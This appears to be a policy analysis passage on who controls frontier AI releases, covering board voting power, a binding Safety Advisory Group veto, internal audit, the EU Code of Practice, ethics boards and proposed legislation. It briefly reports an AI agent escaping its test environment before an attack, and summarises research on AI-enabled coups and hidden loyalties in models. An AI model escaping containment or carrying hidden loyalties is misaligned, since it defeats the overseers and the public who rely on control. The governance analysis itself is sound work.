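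Preferences about compute may not be single-peaked, though. A director might most want a small, safe run but prefer a very large run to a medium one, believing that a medium run carries a serious risk without keeping the company ahead of its rivals. Suppose this director's favourite cap is 1 and the other four propose 2, 3, 10 and 10. If the director honestly proposes 1, the median is 3. If the director prefers 10 to 3, they do better by proposing 10, which makes the median 10, even though they are the most cautious member of the board.

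## Proposed changes to who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scores zero on every measure of voting power because the chief executive can reject its advice. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group.

### Making the SAG's findings binding

The institute's seven reviewers found binding authority and independent oversight weak across the industry. They also complained that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. If leadership can reject the SAG's advice, OpenAI can release a model that the SAG considers unsafe and still comply fully with its framework.

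The recommendation is a single line and does not spell out the new rule. It most naturally means that the SAG could block a release but not order one. In a model with three voters, the executive, the board committee and the SAG each vote yes or no, which gives eight combinations, and a release needs the consent of everyone who holds a veto.

| | Executive and committee hold vetoes | SAG also holds a veto |
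|---|---|---|
| Combinations that permit release | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Executive's Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Committee's Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SAG's Shapley–Shubik index | 0 | 1/3 |
| SAG's power to prevent | 0 | 1 |
| Executive's power to initiate | 1/3 | 1/7 |

If the SAG's findings were binding in both directions, so that leadership also had to release whatever the group approved, the executive would become the dummy voter, and the SAG and the committee would each have an index of 1/2. Nobody seems to want that, so such a rule would need careful wording.

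The proposal's main weakness is that OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms. An executive who replaced members who voted no would in effect hold two of the three vetoes. The reform would be much stronger if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is made up of OpenAI Foundation directors, also chose the SAG's members or had to approve their removal.

The SAG also depends on the staff who test the models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, leadership can reorganise the staff who write the SAG's reports, and a binding vote wouldn't change that.

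OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the recommendation. In November, it wrote only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which suggests it isn't moving towards a binding vote.

### The cost of another veto

Adding vetoes stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. If each body with a veto independently rejects 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, two vetoes let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of dangerous models and block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of safe ones. Three vetoes let through 2.7% of dangerous models and block 27% of safe ones.

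If five in every 100 models were dangerous, the extra veto would prevent about 0.3 dangerous releases per 100 models and block nearly eight more safe ones, or roughly 24 safe models for each dangerous release prevented. The veto would be worth adding if a dangerous release would kill thousands of people, but not if it would modestly increase fraud. Many of the blocked models would be released later with better safeguards.

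The real benefit would probably be smaller, because all three bodies would rely on the same test reports. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the third body would probably miss it too.

Vetoes can also slow an urgent response. A new version that fixes a security flaw is a release too, so customers would keep using the flawed version until every veto holder agreed. A sensible rule would require every veto holder's consent to widen access to a model but let any one of them restrict it. It would also need a deadline for the SAG to respond. If silence after ten days counted as consent, a busy group could let a dangerous model through. If it counted as refusal, the group could block a release without giving a reason.

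Executives may also try to avoid the process. OpenAI's framework exempts most incremental updates, so a company could divide a large change into several small ones. In one case, reported by The New York Times in 2024, a former OpenAI employee said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board that the two companies shared. Microsoft first disputed the account, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead before the board reviewed it.

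### Separate directors, staff and lawyers

Other reforms would strengthen powers that an overseeing body already has. Not For Private Gain wants the OpenAI Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive who knows how to oversee safety as well as make grants. It has also asked OpenAI to publish how much money, staff and access to its technology the SSC receives, so that outsiders can track changes over time.

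Paul Christiano, the second foundation-only director the coalition asked for, joined in September. But the SSC appears to have five members, and three of them still sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by simple majority, replacing one of those three with another foundation-only director would give foundation-only directors control of it.

Not For Private Gain also asks whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers. If the SSC tried to stop a training run and executives replied that its contract covers only releases, a lawyer who works for the company couldn't easily advise the committee on the dispute. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, directors who serve on both boards get training on their duties to each from the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel, so the company helps teach them when to oppose it.

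The overlap between the boards also weakens a protection against changes to the rules. The company needs the foundation's written approval for steps such as changing its mission, selling material assets or creating new stock that can elect directors. Since most foundation directors also serve on the company's board, they would largely be approving their own request. The foundation must still give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its own shares.

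Separation has drawbacks, since directors who serve on both boards hear about products and problems earlier, and separate staff might duplicate the SAG's work. But Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, can already attend the company's board meetings without being a member, and METR's staff have employee-like access at Anthropic. OpenAI could give a few SSC employees similar access. That looks like the easiest useful reform, because part-time directors may not otherwise learn of dangers that would justify a veto.

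### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk between three groups, in an arrangement called the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied it to AI companies:

- **Operational teams** build and run the models, and manage the risks that their own work creates.
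- **Risk and compliance staff** advise the operational teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- **Internal auditors** check whether the other two groups' work is effective, and report to the board rather than to management.

Schuett argued that this division could expose gaps where each team assumes another is handling a risk. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he added that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

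An internal auditor would check, for instance, whether staff had left bad results out of a report to the SAG, but would not approve or refuse a model. At OpenAI, an auditor might have asked in the spring of 2026 who was supposed to tell the SSC about an AI agent that escaped its test environment. With that settled, the committee could have received the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack. An audit would have been of little use once the attack had begun, because the attack lasted only a weekend.

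Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. The usual protection against capture is to let the board's audit committee appoint and dismiss the chief auditor. At OpenAI, the agreements with the attorneys general require an audit and risk committee on the company's board, but the SSC, which can halt a release, belongs to the foundation's board. Unless the rules sent audit reports to both committees, the SSC might not see them.

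Companies had made only a modest start on auditing by 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an internal or external audit function in Meta's or xAI's framework that year, and the audits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks mostly concerned security. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to hire outside auditors, who could add to an internal audit team's work but would know much less about the company's day-to-day operations.

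### The responsibility rules in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar division of labour in its safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. Signatories must assign four responsibilities. They can choose how, but the Code presumes that they comply if they follow this pattern:

| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
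|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | The executives who run the activities that create it, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run those activities |
| Assurance | A chief auditor or similar person, supported by internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors |

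The requirement for a separate monitoring executive is the most demanding. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, is also its chief science officer. If he is the executive who monitors risk under the Code, Anthropic lacks the separation the Code describes. It may have assigned that role to someone else, or it may argue that its arrangement is equally suitable.

The Code also requires management to oversee whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include letting staff challenge risk decisions and not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about serious risks, but it doesn't make either a separate duty.

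A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must normally define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

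The rules improve the overseeing committee's information more than its power, and they don't give it a veto. A company could assign the four responsibilities correctly and still go ahead with a launch after a board committee had read every report and objected.

They also give the regulator better information. When a company puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains how it decided to proceed. The company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must still cover the decision in an interim report. European officials may therefore learn who approved a model at Google, for example, although the public can't tell.

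The Code is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code and California's Senate Bill 53 into model text for developers to adopt. METR warned that it did not believe the result reduced risks to acceptable levels, which is a reason not to treat compliance as proof of safety.

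### Designing an AI ethics board

An ethics board is a group of advisers or judges, often from outside the company, who are not company directors. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier identified five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

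The three authors offered options rather than a single design, partly because earlier boards had failed in different ways. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one member. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted for years but could only advise. In 2022 its members voted eight to four against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway, nine members resigned, and the company then paused the project.

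At Axon, a board with no formal power stopped a product, at least for a while, by resigning publicly. It could do that only once, though, and a company that expects objections could appoint members who are unlikely to resign.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's social networks, is a stronger design. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta funded it through a separate trust so that it couldn't easily cut the funding after an unwelcome ruling. But the board usually rules after Meta has acted, and Meta can restore a removed post. A board that reviewed AI models would have to rule before launch, with access to secret test results, and its mistakes could do much more harm.

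An ethics board would make the most difference at companies such as Google and Meta, which have not disclosed any body that can halt a release independently of their executives. OpenAI already has such a body, the SSC, and would gain more from giving it staff than from adding another board.

### Preventing control by one person or a small group

Most release rules are meant to keep dangerous models from the public. Another concern is that a few people will keep the most capable models for themselves. A veto over releases can make this more likely, because the company's leaders may still have access to a model that the public can't use.

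*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which AI helps someone seize power. A leader attempting this normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse. Advanced AI systems loyal to the leader could replace them. Developers could also build in hidden loyalties that no test detects, or a few senior people could have sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in cyberattack, strategy and weapons design.

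The three researchers want companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems among several groups. They want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Under these proposals, no chief executive could single-handedly approve a powerful model for internal use or secretly change whose instructions it follows.

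Giving more people access to a dangerous model increases the risk that someone will misuse it or let it be stolen. A company could limit use to a small team and still let directors, auditors and a government office inspect records of how the team uses it.

OpenAI puts more weight on competition. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as preferring an industry with many successful companies to a race with a single winner.

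Competition limits what one company can do to its customers and rivals, but it does little to limit what a chief executive can do inside the company. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for not promising to pause alone. Spreading power across five companies helps less if one or two people control each of them.

### Public and shared control of releases

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the law take some of these decisions away from companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development tied to safety.

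According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of the plan, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.

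Amodei argues that voluntary promises are too fragile because one company that abandons them can endanger the public. A government veto would also solve part of Anthropic's competition problem, since every American developer would face the same rule. Adding a government veto to the three in the three-voter model would give each of the four holders a power index of 1/4, and only one of the 16 possible combinations of votes would permit a release.

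Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, which is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The trial may show whether evaluators can learn much in two weeks, but it won't show how companies would behave under a rule they couldn't drop.

The plan drew objections from opposing sides. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, citing the risk of China catching up. Amodei replies that tighter export controls on chips would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful.

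Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, considers legislation more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

A public veto also moves the problem of who decides into the government. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that officials can act on evidence they don't publish. Amodei's plan would be much safer if it included the court review and disclosure that Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants for any such power.

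OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is less specific. It calls for shared standards that would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and require proof of sufficient safeguards each time models pass a new threshold. Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

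OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold.

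An older promise in OpenAI's Charter would hand over even more, committing the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to explain how it has prepared to keep it. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that none does.

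Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake. A stake that size would bring the government money but little control, because the founders' company holds a majority of the general votes at Anthropic and only the foundation can appoint directors at OpenAI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well within the reach of current developers, would be 36 times the limit. Company boards and chief executives would have no say in the cap. The agreement would depend on each government being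 able to check the other's chips. Neither country has shown much interest in such a cap.

### The authority each proposal would move

| Proposal | Authority it would move | Who would gain it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding SAG findings | To delay or veto | The SAG |
| Separate directors, staff and lawyers | To appoint, for the new directors; the rest makes existing vetoes more usable | The SSC |
| Internal audit | To recommend, on the process rather than the model | Auditors who report to the board |
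| EU Code's responsibility rules | To recommend, with clearer duties to oversee | A board committee and a separate risk executive |
| Ethics board | To recommend, or to veto if its decisions bind | Outside members |
| Rules against concentrated control | To decide on internal use | Several people in place of one |
| Amodei's legislation | To delay or veto | Government agencies |
| OpenAI's shared standards | To amend the rules | Not specified |
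| Ban on superintelligence or an international cap | To decide | Legislators or a group of governments |

Proposals for reform inside the companies focus on advice and vetoes, and mostly don't change who can amend the rules. At OpenAI, the chief executive could therefore accept the strongest proposal, a binding SAG vote, this year and remove it next year after hearing the SAG's advice on the change. The veto would be much harder to remove if changes to the framework also needed the SSC's consent, much as changes to Anthropic's policy need its board's approval.
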